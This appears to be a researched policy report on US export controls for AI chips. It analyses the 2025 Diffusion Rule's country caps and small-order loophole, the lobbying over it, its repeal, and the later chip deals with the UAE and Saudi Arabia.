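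All of these limits are multiples of 15,825, which is very close to the TPP of an H100, so BIS probably picked round numbers of H100s and converted them. BIS aimed to keep each company about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would require. The limits applied to each company separately, and the rule did not restrict how many validated companies could operate in one country.

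Both kinds of company had to protect their data centers with guards or intrusion alarms and meet the "High" level of security that the US government sets for cloud services. They could have no ties to foreign military or intelligence users of concern, and had to stop relying on AI chips and advanced networking equipment from Chinese companies. They also had to track chips in transit and report thefts or losses within 30 days.

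Neither status ruled out Chinese customers altogether. A validated company could not rent computing power to anyone from outside Tier 1 for training the most advanced models, which BIS defined mainly as unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS let validated companies rent out chips for running finished models, and the restriction did not cover training smaller ones. Chinese military and intelligence bodies could not be customers, but an ordinary Chinese company could still have rented a good deal of computing power.

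### What a government would get for signing

The rule let BIS raise a country's cap by up to 100 percent, to about 100,000 H100s, if the country's government gave the United States suitable assurances. The White House told governments that they "can double" their caps by signing an agreement, but in the regulation BIS did not promise any particular increase.

BIS wrote very little about what a government had to do in return. The rule refers to a commitment to protect chips in line with US national security interests. The White House added that the arrangements would align a country's efforts on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. Clean energy has no obvious connection with diversion. Neither document specifies laws that a government had to pass, or requires it to inspect buyers or share customs records. The effect on smuggling would have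 depended on such details, because a law against unlicensed reexport could have helped, while a general promise to cooperate might have changed nothing.

The Departments of State and Commerce would lead the negotiations. An exporter that wanted to sell more than a country's cap allowed could prompt them by using its license application to name the foreign officials to contact. Once the two governments had agreed, BIS would add the country to a list in its regulations. That list was empty on February 25, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), and still empty on July 28, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025).

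A government's main reason to sign may have been to get national validated status for its companies. One paragraph of the rule makes an arrangement between the company's government and the United States a condition of that status. Under another, BIS "may" seek assurances first but doesn't have to. If the arrangement was required, signing would have let each validated company obtain up to 320,000 H100s by 2027, compared with at most 50,000 more for everyone else in the country. BIS could withdraw a company's status if either government cancelled the arrangement.

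### Malaysia under the rule

According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Malaysia was on track to become the world's third-largest data center country by 2026.

Suppose ten unrelated Malaysian companies each bought 1,700 H100s a year without a license, larger companies used up the national cap, and one Malaysian company wanted national validated status. The table shows how many H100s could have arrived by the end of 2027, with and without an agreement that earned the full increase. It uses the stricter reading, under which the company could get that status only if Malaysia signed.

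| Route | No agreement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed orders under the national cap | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Ten small buyers, over three years | 51,000 | 51,000 |
| One national validated company | 0 | 320,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | 471,000 |

Without an agreement, the ten small buyers bring in as many chips as the national cap allows. With an agreement, Malaysia gets 370,000 more chips, but only 50,000 of these come from doubling the cap. Licensed orders then make up about a fifth of the total. A large American company with universal status could add 140,000 chips with or without an agreement, and a second Malaysian company with national status could add another 320,000.

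Smugglers would probably prefer the 51,000 chips that arrive through small buyers, because BIS does not review those sales in advance. Neither the cap nor its doubling affects these chips. An agreement might affect them if it led Malaysian police and customs officers to check on the ten companies, but the rule did not make such checks a condition of the higher cap.

### Faster chips shrink the cap

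The national cap was fixed at 790 million TPP until the end of 2027, while NVIDIA was releasing faster chips. One GB300 GPU has a TPP of 60,000, so the cap was equivalent to about 13,200 GB300s.

| Limit | H100s | GB300 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Review-free threshold, per year | 1,700 | 450 |
| National cap | 50,000 | 13,200 |
| National cap, doubled | 100,000 | 26,300 |
| National validated company, 2027 | 320,000 | 84,400 |

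The 13,200 GB300s nominally have as much computing power as the 50,000 H100s. At 8 bits, however, a GB300 is only about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so 13,200 of them would match about 33,000 H100s. A developer that trained its models at 8 bits would get about a third less computing power under the cap by using the newer chip.

The cap would have shrunk much faster relative to what AI developers were using. BIS raised the limit for a national validated company eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, in line with its forecast of how quickly the largest clusters would grow. That is a doubling every eight months, compared with about every 15 months for the computer thresholds of 1996 to 2002. The national cap did not rise. It was larger than the limit for one validated company at the start of 2025, but would have been less than a sixth of that limit by 2027. BIS planned annual reviews, but only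 to set the caps for later years.

Smugglers would have had fewer chips to choose from, each of them more valuable. The whole cap would fit into 183 GB300 racks. But faster chips would also have helped officials monitor small orders. A seller using the small-order exception had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, which is about 200 H100s but less than one GB300 rack. BIS would therefore have known in advance about every full rack sold this way.

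### What Washington would have learned

The amount of information that BIS received would have depended heavily on how a company bought its chips.

| Route | About the buyer | About the chips' location |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 exception | A one-time certificate, sent to BIS only for buyers with about 16,000 H100s or more | No regular reports |
| Small order | A certificate within 30 days of each shipment, and a notice when the buyer used up its allowance | Advance notice of larger shipments, but no reports after delivery |
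| Ordinary license | The buyer, its stated use and the purchase order, all before the sale | The destination on the license, with no regular reports afterward |
| National validated company | Ownership, foreign ties and a list of customers | An inventory twice a year, and a way to verify that chips had stayed in the country |
| Universal validated company | Ownership and foreign ties, but no regular list of customers | An inventory twice a year, and notice before opening a data center in a new location or moving chips between countries |

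Validated companies would have told BIS the most. A universal company had to give 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new data center, and 60 days' notice before moving them from one country to another. An applicant for national status had to explain how it could verify that its chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal took to travel between the chips and a secure server nearby, since a distant chip cannot reply as quickly as a close one. Both kinds of company had to account for their chips at each data center and open their records and sites to BIS. (Read literally, one clause left Tier 2 data centers out of part of this account. That was probably a drafting mistake, because the same paragraph asked for a complete one.)

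BIS could learn more through the other routes than the table suggests. It could attach reporting conditions to an individual license or send officials for an end-use check. But it would have had to decide to do so in each case, and with small buyers it might not have noticed a problem until the chips were gone. In the Malaysian example, BIS would have known the names of the ten small companies and how much each had bought. To learn whether the companies still had the chips a year later, it would have needed to visit them or ask the Malaysian government to do so.

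The rule would have revealed even less about remote access. Only national validated companies had to list their customers regularly. If one of the ten small companies had installed its H100s in Malaysia and rented them to a Chinese developer, all its certificates could still have been accurate, and an inspector would have found every chip in place.

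## Spring 2025: the argument over caps, small orders and agreements

BIS took public comments on the Diffusion Rule until May 15, 2025, the same day companies had to start complying with most of it. The Trump administration had inherited the rule and was still deciding what to do with it, so companies, foreign governments and think tanks tried to influence the decision. Some wanted agreements with governments on top of the national caps, while others wanted agreements instead of caps, or no caps at all.

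### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, wanted both agreements and caps. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, filed on April 29, 2025, it asked the administration to keep the rule and tighten it. It wanted officials to review more small orders and BIS to get more money to enforce the controls. It also suggested letting Tier 2 countries obtain more chips if they signed agreements to prevent smuggling. Anthropic had sent the White House much the same proposals in March, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls*.

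For countries with a high risk of smuggling, Anthropic wanted to make an agreement compulsory. Before such a country could host data centers with more than 50,000 chips from US companies, its government would have to:

- align its export controls with those of the United States
- take security measures against chip smuggling and remote access from China
- stop its companies from working with the Chinese military

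These terms are much more specific than the Diffusion Rule, which let BIS double a country's cap in return for "assurances" but barely described them. Aligned export controls would give the local police a reason to investigate resellers. The second condition also covers remote access, which a law against unlicensed shipments would not. But none of the three conditions requires a government to tell the United States where its chips are or to admit American inspectors. A government could pass the right laws and enforce them badly without Washington knowing.

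Anthropic also did not say whether the figure of 50,000 applied to each data center or to the whole country. The figure counted chips instead of computing power, so as chips got faster, a country could have built far more computing power before its government had to sign an agreement. By TPP, 50,000 GB300 GPUs are equal to about 190,000 H100s.

Under Anthropic's proposal, a government that refused to sign would still have faced a cap. On the day Anthropic filed its comment, Freifeld of Reuters reported in *Trump officials eye changes to Biden era AI chip export rules* that the administration might instead abolish the tiers and rely on a worldwide license requirement combined with government-to-government agreements. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said in March that he wanted to include export controls in trade talks. Such an agreement might get the United States lower tariffs, but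 it would do nothing about diversion unless the negotiators also asked for measures against it.

Anthropic also opposed any delay, arguing that Chinese companies were already stockpiling chips and would use the extra time to buy more. It pointed out that they had ordered $16 billion worth of NVIDIA's H20, a weaker chip, before the United States restricted it that April. This is good evidence that Chinese companies stock up when they expect a restriction. But those orders were legal, so they don't show how many restricted chips the companies could have obtained through other countries during a delay.

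Anthropic had a commercial interest in the controls. Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025) note in the Rhodium Group report *Silent Saboteurs* that Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models they keep private, and that Chinese developers who give similar models away can force the two companies' prices down. Controls that slow those developers would help both. Anthropic also wrote that a chip shortage was holding back American AI developers, so it might have found computing power easier to get if fewer chips had gone abroad. Its interests did not fully match those of its investor Amazon, since the large cloud companies broadly opposed the rule.

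### Thirty companies and 50,970 chips

Anthropic put the price of 1,700 H100s, the limit for small orders, at about $40 million. In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a summary published the day after its comment, it warned that people could avoid scrutiny by making multiple purchases just under the limit. One buyer could not lawfully have done this, because the limit applied to each buyer's total for the year, but several buyers could have.

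If thirty companies in one Tier 2 country had each bought 1,699 H100s, the most that fit under the threshold, together they would have had 50,970 chips, at a cost of about $1.2 billion. That is more than the country's cap for three years, which CSIS converts to 49,901 H100s. The companies could have bought the chips in one year without applying for a license, then bought the same number again the following January.

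*U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), also pointed out within days of the rule's publication that it was unclear how the United States would stop people from setting up fictitious companies to place small orders. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, described the same loophole in May.

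BIS might have noticed thirty new companies each ordering one chip less than the limit, because sellers had to send it paperwork on these orders. But its staff would have had to compare the companies' certificates and act before the chips shipped. Anthropic's request for more enforcement money was therefore closely tied to its worry about small orders.

The example also combines two different problems. If all thirty companies are honest, no chips go to China, but the country ends up with about twice as many as the cap seems to allow. That undermines the cap as a limit on computing power, though thirty separate owners would find it hard to train a frontier model together. If the companies are dishonest, the smuggler behind them doesn't need thirty, because one shell company with $40 million could get 1,699 chips. It could do so whatever the size of the national cap, so the threshold probably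 mattered more than the cap for smuggling.

For countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, the threshold was still stricter than the earlier rules, under which most companies had needed no license. Repealing the rule because of its loophole would therefore have restored a much larger one. Buyers in the Gulf states, however, already needed licenses, and CSIS expected some countries in that position to gain from the exception for small orders.

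Reviewing more orders would also have left officials less time for suspicious buyers. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stated that the overwhelming majority of chip orders fell under the threshold, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organizations with clearly harmless purposes. If a hospital needed a license for fifty GPUs to analyze scans, officials from as many as four departments could examine the application, and the hospital might wait months.

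But the administration could lower the threshold below 1,700 without reviewing every order. One of Freifeld's sources said officials were considering a threshold of 500 H100s, and the Carnegie Endowment proposed about 300. The table applies Anthropic's price to each figure and shows how many separate buyers could together match the national cap in one year.

| Threshold | H100s | Approximate cost | GB300 GPUs | Buyers needed to match the cap |
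|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule | 1,700 | $40 million | 450 | 30 |
| Option before Trump officials | 500 | $12 million | 130 | 100 |
| Carnegie Endowment | 300 | $7 million | 80 | 167 |

A smuggler could still use shell companies under a lower threshold, but would need nearly six times as many with a threshold of 300 as with one of 1,700, and each company would need a believable reason to buy AI chips.

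Most universities would probably have lost little from a lower threshold. PISM estimated that Poland had about 5,000 advanced GPUs in total, mainly in universities and research centers, so hardly any Polish institution can have needed 1,700 in one year. The Carnegie Endowment also thought the original threshold was higher than research and small-scale commercial use typically required. A lower threshold would have been more restrictive for buyers of the newest hardware. One full GB300 rack is equal to about 270 H100s, so a university that bought complete racks could have had six a year under the original threshold, but only one at either 500 or 300.

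The Carnegie Endowment wanted to double its threshold every year for three years, from 300 to 2,400 H100s, to keep up with faster chips. The final figure would be well above the limit the threshold was meant to tighten. CSIS cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years. If so, the threshold would have grown faster than chip performance, and a buyer could have received more of the latest GPUs each year without review. Anthropic did not propose a figure. It wanted the End-User Review Committee, the interagency group that decides which companies go on the Entity List, to set one by weighing the risk of smuggling against the burden on commerce.

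### The companies that opposed the caps

NVIDIA condemned the rule on January 13, before it was published, arguing that it would do nothing for US security and would control technology already found in gaming PCs. The complaint about gaming PCs was weak, because BIS had left chips that were not designed or marketed for data centers out of the national caps. Whether the complaint about security was right depends on what the caps were for. NVIDIA did not explain why a worldwide license requirement would fail to catch any of the shell companies that were buying its chips.

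Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, made a broader case to members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He told them that the American chip industry was already being pushed out of China and that the rule would force it to retreat from the rest of the world too (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*). This was an exaggeration, because buyers from Tier 1 faced no cap and most Tier 2 countries were nowhere near theirs. By CSIS's count, only four Tier 2 countries had plans for more than a gigawatt of AI data centers, compared with nine of the 18 foreign countries in Tier 1. While chips were scarce, NVIDIA could also have sold many of the chips it withheld from Malaysia to buyers in Australia or Texas.

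The threat to NVIDIA was more serious in the long run, because the caps would have limited some of its fastest-growing markets. For example, NVIDIA had a $4.3 billion partnership in Malaysia with the conglomerate YTL. Fortune (2025) reported that NVIDIA earned more from chip sales abroad than in the United States, and that 17 percent of its revenue came from China. NVIDIA had lobbied against the rule alongside Microsoft and Oracle.

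NVIDIA and Anthropic also argued publicly about Anthropic's examples of smuggling, in which smugglers hid processors in a fake pregnancy bump and packed GPUs with live lobsters. An NVIDIA spokesperson called these "tall tales" and accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators. Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia claims, Chinese smugglers have used live lobsters* pointed out that both incidents had happened. But the fake bump contained ordinary Intel processors, and NVIDIA was right that nobody could hide a large AI server that way. Neither incident has much to do with how many chips a country should be able to import.

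In February, Microsoft took a more moderate position. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, it asked the administration to drop the numerical limits but keep the security standards for data centers and the restrictions on how customers could use them. It also wanted the Commerce Department to have enough staff to process applications and enforce the rule. Microsoft argued that the caps were driving customers away before they took effect, because a company in Poland or India could not be sure of getting more computing power when it needed it.

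Good security standards might well prevent more diversion than a cap, since they apply to the building where the chips are. But the strictest standards in the rule applied only to validated companies, and without a cap many companies would have had no reason to seek validation. The administration could have solved this by making the same standards a condition of every large license. That would have kept the part of the rule that Microsoft liked and still covered companies that never sought validation.

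Microsoft's plans explain some of its concern. It intended to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States, and had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland. With universal validated status, it would have been exempt from the national caps, but it could have placed no more than 7 percent of its computing power in any one Tier 2 country. This limit was a more immediate problem for Oracle, which planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia. CSIS expected that investment to put more than 7 percent of Oracle's computing power there.

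CSIS also thought that the rule would push customers in Tier 2 toward the large American cloud companies. Local data centers would have trouble getting enough chips, and their owners might have to lease the buildings to an American company or leave them half empty. The big cloud companies were therefore fighting a rule that would have hurt their smaller foreign competitors more than themselves. This makes it somewhat harder to dismiss their opposition as pure self-interest, although they may have expected to earn more with no limits.

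### Allies in the second tier

The 17 European Union members in Tier 2 included Poland, Greece, Portugal and the three Baltic states. On the day BIS released the rule, the European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk." In the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, the ministers warned that the rule could divide the EU's single market. Members of the European Parliament raised the same objection with the Commission, according to the Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025).

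The single market was a practical problem as well as a diplomatic one. Goods normally move from Germany to Poland without a customs check, so no border officer would have noticed a server going from an uncapped country to a capped one. The American license requirement would still have applied, but BIS would have had to enforce it through the companies' records.

In the short term, the caps would have had very little effect on most of these countries. Poland's 5,000 GPUs were a tenth of the 50,000 it could import by the end of 2027. PISM called the immediate consequences minor but worried that 50,000 chips might be too few in later years for a Polish company to build a leading model. CSIS thought the insult mattered too, arguing that forbidding countries to compete is very different from telling them they are unlikely to win.

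Moving countries between tiers could have addressed much of this criticism. The Carnegie Endowment wanted the whole EU, Switzerland and Israel in the favored group because they posed little risk of smuggling and were valuable markets. If Carnegie was right about the risk, this change would have barely weakened security. It would not have satisfied Malaysia or the Gulf states, whose data centers were among the main reasons for having caps.

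### Would buyers turn to China?

Critics of the caps most often warned that countries would buy Chinese chips instead. In mid-April seven Republican senators asked Lutnick to withdraw the rule, predicting it would push Tier 2 buyers toward "unregulated cheap substitutes" from China. Microsoft compared the situation with 5G mobile networks, where Chinese suppliers had expanded rapidly a decade earlier.

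China had few such chips to sell in 2025. CSIS put Huawei's Ascend 910B at 280 to 400 teraFLOPS and NVIDIA's most advanced Blackwell chip at 2,250. It also cited forecasts that China would have made 1.8 million Ascend chips by the end of the year, while American companies would have 14.3 million AI chips, most of them faster, in the United States alone. Chinese companies wanted the Ascend chips for themselves. Huang told Congress that Huawei was rapidly expanding its efforts to build AI data centers in other countries, but Goujon and colleagues had found in February that none of Huawei's overseas data centers yet had the hardware to run AI applications.

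It was less clear how long this would last. Anthropic wrote that only about 20 percent of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips were free of defects, and that this share had not improved since 2020. Goujon and colleagues cited a *Financial Times* report that the share for Ascend chips had risen from 20 to 40 percent in the past year. Such an increase would give Huawei twice as many working chips from the same factory, and a buyer in Malaysia might then have found a Chinese supplier before the American caps expired.

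CSIS was more concerned about a slower change. It expected Tier 2 countries to accept American terms in public while looking for ways to depend less on Washington. They might pool their money to design simpler chips for particular industries, or build on free Chinese models instead of American ones. This is plausible, but it would take years. CSIS recognized that an administration might accept the resentment in order to stay ahead if it expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks, within two or three years. Anthropic expected something close to that by 2027. Someone who thought such systems were twenty years away would have had much less reason to support the caps.

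The critics also cited DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that had trained a model comparable to the best American ones on just over 2,000 GPUs, as an article in The Diplomat noted. By their argument, a cap of 50,000 would not stop anyone from building a top model. Goujon and colleagues argued that efficiency did not make large numbers of chips less important, since developers with more chips could use the same techniques to train a better model. DeepSeek had said that its lack of advanced chips was holding it back.

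If the article was right, though, its argument counts against generous thresholds as well as caps. If 2,000 chips are enough for a leading model, two shell companies that each buy 1,699 could supply a Chinese developer. That makes the large national cap less useful and the review of small orders more important.

### Caps as bargaining power

The Carnegie Endowment saw the Diffusion Rule as a compromise between controlling powerful AI, promoting American products, and gaining leverage over other governments. The caps directly served the aim of control. They also created leverage, because the United States could offer to raise a country's cap in return for commitments. A government whose companies could already import chips freely had no reason to make any.

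That offer would have helped some countries more than others. Poland had used only a tenth of its original cap, so doubling it would have made little difference. Malaysia had much more to gain. CSIS cited a projection that Malaysian data centers would have about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity by 2027, nearly half of it suited to NVIDIA's most advanced chips. The national cap would allow 183 GB300 racks. At 130 kilowatts per rack, which some Malaysian data centers could support, these would use about 24 megawatts, or around 1 percent of the capacity suited to such chips.

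Another 24 megawatts would hardly have helped Malaysia, so its government would have wanted validated status for its companies or a move to the favored group, but the rule offered no path into that group. The Carnegie Endowment wanted the United States to tell governments openly that they could move up if they made an attractive offer. CSIS suggested an intermediate "Tier 2A," with higher caps for countries that had large data center investments at risk and agreed to step up enforcement of export controls. Either plan would have given governments a reason to act against smuggling.

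A cap could also have helped the United States enforce an agreement after the signing. If Malaysia had signed and then ignored a smuggling ring, the United States could have lowered Malaysia's cap again, but recovering chips that had already arrived would have been much harder. However, the threat of a lower cap would have done little unless American officials could find out about the smuggling.

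The same limits that gave the United States leverage also caused the resentment. A government that doesn't expect to reach its cap has no reason to sign an agreement, while a tight cap encourages it to look for other suppliers. The United States would have had the most bargaining power while Chinese chips were scarce and slow, so it had a reason to negotiate early and other governments had a reason to wait.

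Some officials thought the United States could get more by restricting every country and then negotiating exemptions one at a time. The Carnegie Endowment supported hard bargaining in some cases. For example, it wanted the Gulf states to end their investments in China's AI and chip industries, and India to crack down on chip smuggling and lower its trade barriers. But it warned against trading advanced chips for unrelated favors, such as larger purchases of American soybeans, because each such demand uses up bargaining power that could have gone toward preventing diversion.

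It also questioned whether the government had enough staff to negotiate with every country. The Biden administration had taken months to help arrange the deal between Microsoft and G42, and had failed to reach a broader agreement with the Emirati government. With dozens of countries to deal with at once, and thousands of license applications waiting for a common policy, officials might have blocked exports they did not want to stop. The tiers set a default for every country during the talks, so even a government that signed no agreement would have known what its companies could buy.

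Another possibility was to restrict only the countries where smugglers were known to operate. In early May, Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Rescind Global Chip Curbs, Prep New AI Restrictions* reported that officials planned to impose controls on countries that had diverted chips to China, including Malaysia and Thailand. The Carnegie Endowment expected smugglers to move on, perhaps to India or Latin America, much as smuggling had appeared in Southeast Asia after the United States extended its controls to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023. A worldwide rule would have left them fewer places to go, but it also restricted many countries with no smuggling problem. Thailand's government said it was waiting for details. Malaysia's trade ministry said the technology industry needed clear and consistent policies.

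## From May 2025: bilateral deals in place of the caps

On May 13, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was repealing the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying with it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." None of these reasons concerns diversion, and BIS did not argue that the caps would have failed to stop smuggling or that smuggling was too rare to justify them.

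Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised a replacement but gave no date. In the meantime, the administration negotiated with governments one at a time, starting that week with the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

### What stayed in force

BIS also promised a regulation to formalize the repeal. Fourteen months later, the worldwide license requirement remained in the regulations, as BIS acknowledged in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). In practice, however, BIS had returned to roughly the October 2023 license requirements. A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could again buy any number of H100s without a license application going to BIS first.

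Buyers in the Gulf still needed licenses. *Trump Administration Modifies Direction of Regulating AI Chips* (2025), by the law firm O'Melveny, correctly states that the 2023 license requirement remained for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but it also wrongly lists both among the countries that exporters could supply without further review.

The repeal therefore left the United States with much more bargaining power over some countries than others. The Gulf governments wanted hundreds of thousands of chips and needed American consent to get them, so they had a reason to make promises. Malaysia's companies already had unrestricted access to chips, so all the United States could offer Malaysia's government on chips was a promise not to take that access away.

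BIS issued three guidance documents with the repeal, and Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists them. One covered how sellers could recognize a customer that might divert chips. In another, BIS warned about the use of American chips to train AI models for Chinese developers. The third concerned Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS thought Huawei had probably obtained these chips through violations of US export controls, so a company that used them risked breaking American law too. That gave a Gulf data center a legal reason to avoid Chinese chips, whatever its government had promised. But the guidance relied mostly on companies and did not involve foreign police or customs officers.

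### The framework with the UAE

On May 15, 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments announced the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership." Its main project is a data center campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, built by the Emirati company G42. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, will use NVIDIA's GB300s.

The Commerce Department did not publish the agreement, only a four-paragraph summary, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, which mentions "a set of joint commitments" to protect technology but doesn't list them. The department's press release, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), gives a little more detail. The UAE promised stringent measures against diversion, and both governments promised to improve "Know-Your-Customer" checks, in which a data center's operator finds out who is really renting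 its computers. Only US hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest cloud data centers, such as Microsoft and Amazon) and approved cloud providers could use the campus. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick added that American companies would operate the data centers.

Having American operators is probably the most useful of these terms. Microsoft has staff, assets and other licenses that the US government can reach, so it has far more to lose than a reseller in Dubai. But cloud companies rent computers to other people, and neither document specifies which customers an operator must turn away, so it is impossible to tell whether an ordinary Chinese company could rent capacity there. The documents also don't cover Chinese equipment, which G42 had reportedly agreed to remove under its 2024 arrangement with Microsoft.

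Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, described the safeguards as regular audits, third-party validation and active oversight by both governments, according to UAE Preferred's *UAE Perspectives*. This description leaves open who carries out the audits, who reads the results and whether American inspectors can arrive unannounced. The public documents contain no penalty for breaking a promise.

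The two governments had agreed to set up a working group within 30 days to carry out the framework and monitor progress. Its first interagency meeting was on March 26, 2026, ten months later. The State Department's account, reprinted in UAE Preferred's *US UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership*, describes the group as a place to "establish clear expectations" on export controls and investment screening. Officials planned technical exchanges on how to implement those controls. The most important details about diversion were apparently still under discussion after the United States had approved large sales.

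### What the United States licensed, and what arrived

The United States did not grant the first license until October 2025, when NVIDIA received one for chips worth tens of billions of dollars. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports, citing Bloomberg, that American companies would operate all of these chips in their own Emirati data centers and that none would go to G42. It also reports that the UAE could buy up to 500,000 chips under the May agreement, though the official documents give no number.

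On November 19, the Department of Commerce announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 and Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements," which the department did not describe and was still discussing with the companies at the time.

If the department was counting single GPUs, 35,000 GB300s have a combined TPP of 2.1 billion, the same as about 133,000 H100s. If it meant superchips with two GPUs each, both figures double. The table compares this with the limits in the Diffusion Rule.

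| Quantity | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|
| National cap for 2025 through 2027 | 50,000 |
| National cap, doubled by an agreement | 100,000 |
| One national validated company, end of 2025 | 100,000 |
| G42's approval, November 2025 | 133,000 |
| One national validated company, end of 2026 | 270,000 |
| 500,000 GB300 GPUs | 1,900,000 |

A single approval for one company was therefore more than two and a half times the original cap for the whole country. The approval was less of a break with the old rule than this comparison suggests, because G42 might have become a validated company and received even more by the end of 2026. But the duties of a validated company were public, and they included providing an inventory twice a year and a list of customers. The public cannot tell whether the November approval requires G42 to provide either.

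Al Otaiba announced in May 2026 that the first batch of chips approved in November had reached the UAE, according to Lokmat Times' *UAE-US AI partnership sets 'global benchmark' for secure tech cooperation*. He didn't say how many. Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that by early December G42 had completed the campus's first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity. At 130 kilowatts for each rack of 72 GPUs, the 35,000 chips the United States approved for G42 in November 2025 would need about 63 megawatts, so the two buildings have room for many more, even allowing for cooling.

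### From licenses to a list of approved companies

By then, G42 no longer needed a license. On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE out of the groups of countries that it considers a concern for missile technology and chemical and biological weapons, and into a favored one. It kept the license requirement for AI chips, with exceptions for approved recipients. These are:

- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
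- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

These recipients can import any number of chips. The American companies are also free of the Diffusion Rule's limit, which would have barred them from placing more than 7 percent of their computing power in the UAE. Everyone else in the country still has to apply for a license. Aleria, another Abu Dhabi company, was not on the July list, so it would have needed separate permission for any chips it installed in the UAE. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) shows that G42 was not the only Emirati company placing large orders.

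The exception for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise. If the two have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to stay on the list. BIS did not define the term. BIS could investigate and punish G42 more easily if the company had to move its headquarters to the United States, but little would change in Abu Dhabi if registering a holding company in Delaware were enough.

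Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which review ordinary license applications, have no role in this procedure. A company needs approval only once, whereas under the license system officials could examine each large order and refuse it even if they had approved earlier ones.

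The July rule probably left the United States knowing less about where chips are. It does not require inventories, customer lists or site visits for approved companies. G42 may still have to meet the conditions from November 2025, but neither government has explained whether they apply to chips that G42 now imports without a license. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and requirements based on a chip's use or user still apply, so G42 is barred from knowingly supplying a weapons program.

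The rule also did not rest on a published record of compliance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the UAE's cooperation against diversion and its export control system, which BIS called a regional leader. But the press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), emphasized the military partnership, including the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli bombing of Iran that began in February 2026 (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). The UAE may have earned the favor with that support, but the support is not evidence that its government can keep chips from reaching China.

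### G42's tracking system

G42 is building a "common operating picture," which could become the most informative safeguard in any of these deals. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes it as a pilot that would show American partners, in real time, where US chips in the UAE are and who is using them. The system would use cryptography to track every job on a cluster, down to individual tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process). It would then check that the users were authorized.

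If the system worked, it would help with remote access, the only route that inspectors cannot detect by counting chips. A Chinese developer renting computing power through a shell company in Singapore would leave a record of how much it used and when. Someone would still have to find out who owned the shell company, because cryptography can prove which account ran a job but not who controls the account.

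Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that the system "could allow" complete transparency about the clusters that G42 owns and uses. He also called it voluntary, so G42 could presumably stop using it, and the American companies on the same campus don't have to take part. Because G42 is building its own monitoring system, the system's value depends on whether American officials can test it and see the raw records. In March 2026 the State Department still described the company as "exploring" it.

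### Saudi Arabia

The Saudi deal took longer and is even harder to examine. During Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington in November 2025, the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on AI and, a day later, a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. The White House wrote that the memorandum would give Saudi Arabia access to American systems while "protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence," as quoted by the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI). When Nextgov/FCW reporter Alexandra Kelley asked for details, the White House said it had none to give, she reports in *U.S. and Saudi Arabia Commit to New AI Agreement*.

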